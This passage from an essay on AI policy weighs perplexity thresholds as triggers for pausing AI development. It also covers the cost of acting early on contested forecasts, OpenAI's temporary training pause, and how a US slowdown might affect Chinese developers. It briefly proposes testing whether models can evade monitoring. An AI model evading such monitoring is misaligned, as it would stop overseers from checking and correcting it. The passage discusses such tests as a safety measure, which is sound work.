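Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining. He and Kaplan therefore disagree less about the facts than about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan would combine capability benchmarks with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies. Pachocki also wants other measurements alongside perplexity. They could agree to stop when any one of several measures passed its limit. That would catch more of the dangerous models, including ones like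 o3, but it would also stop more of the harmless ones.

A perplexity limit has another weakness as a bargain with sceptics. Ben agreed to drain the reservoir if it cracked because he didn't expect a crack. He would be much less willing to agree to drain it at a certain water level if he expected the water to reach that level but didn't think it dangerous. Similarly, someone who doubts that AI will become dangerous may still expect loss to fall below 0.70 soon, so for them accepting the limit would be nearly the same as agreeing to stop. The bargain is also harder to make because nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, as Yudkowsky remarks in a passage Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

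### Who pays for acting early?

A sceptic can fairly object to paying for precautions based on someone else's forecast. But waiting also imposes one person's forecast on everyone. If Ben persuades the owners to do nothing, people below the dam who agree with Ada are exposed to what they consider a 20% risk.

A common rule can reduce the disadvantage of acting early, because competitors have to follow it too. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company has been making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

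Competitors in other countries might not join a slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. Chinese developers learn partly from the newest American models, so if American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would be delayed too and the gap might hardly change.

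Delaying releases wouldn't slow research inside the companies, though, and Anthropic's threshold covers the acceleration of that research. Limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate research would slow it, but the United States would lose part of its lead. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests it probably wouldn't lose all of it.
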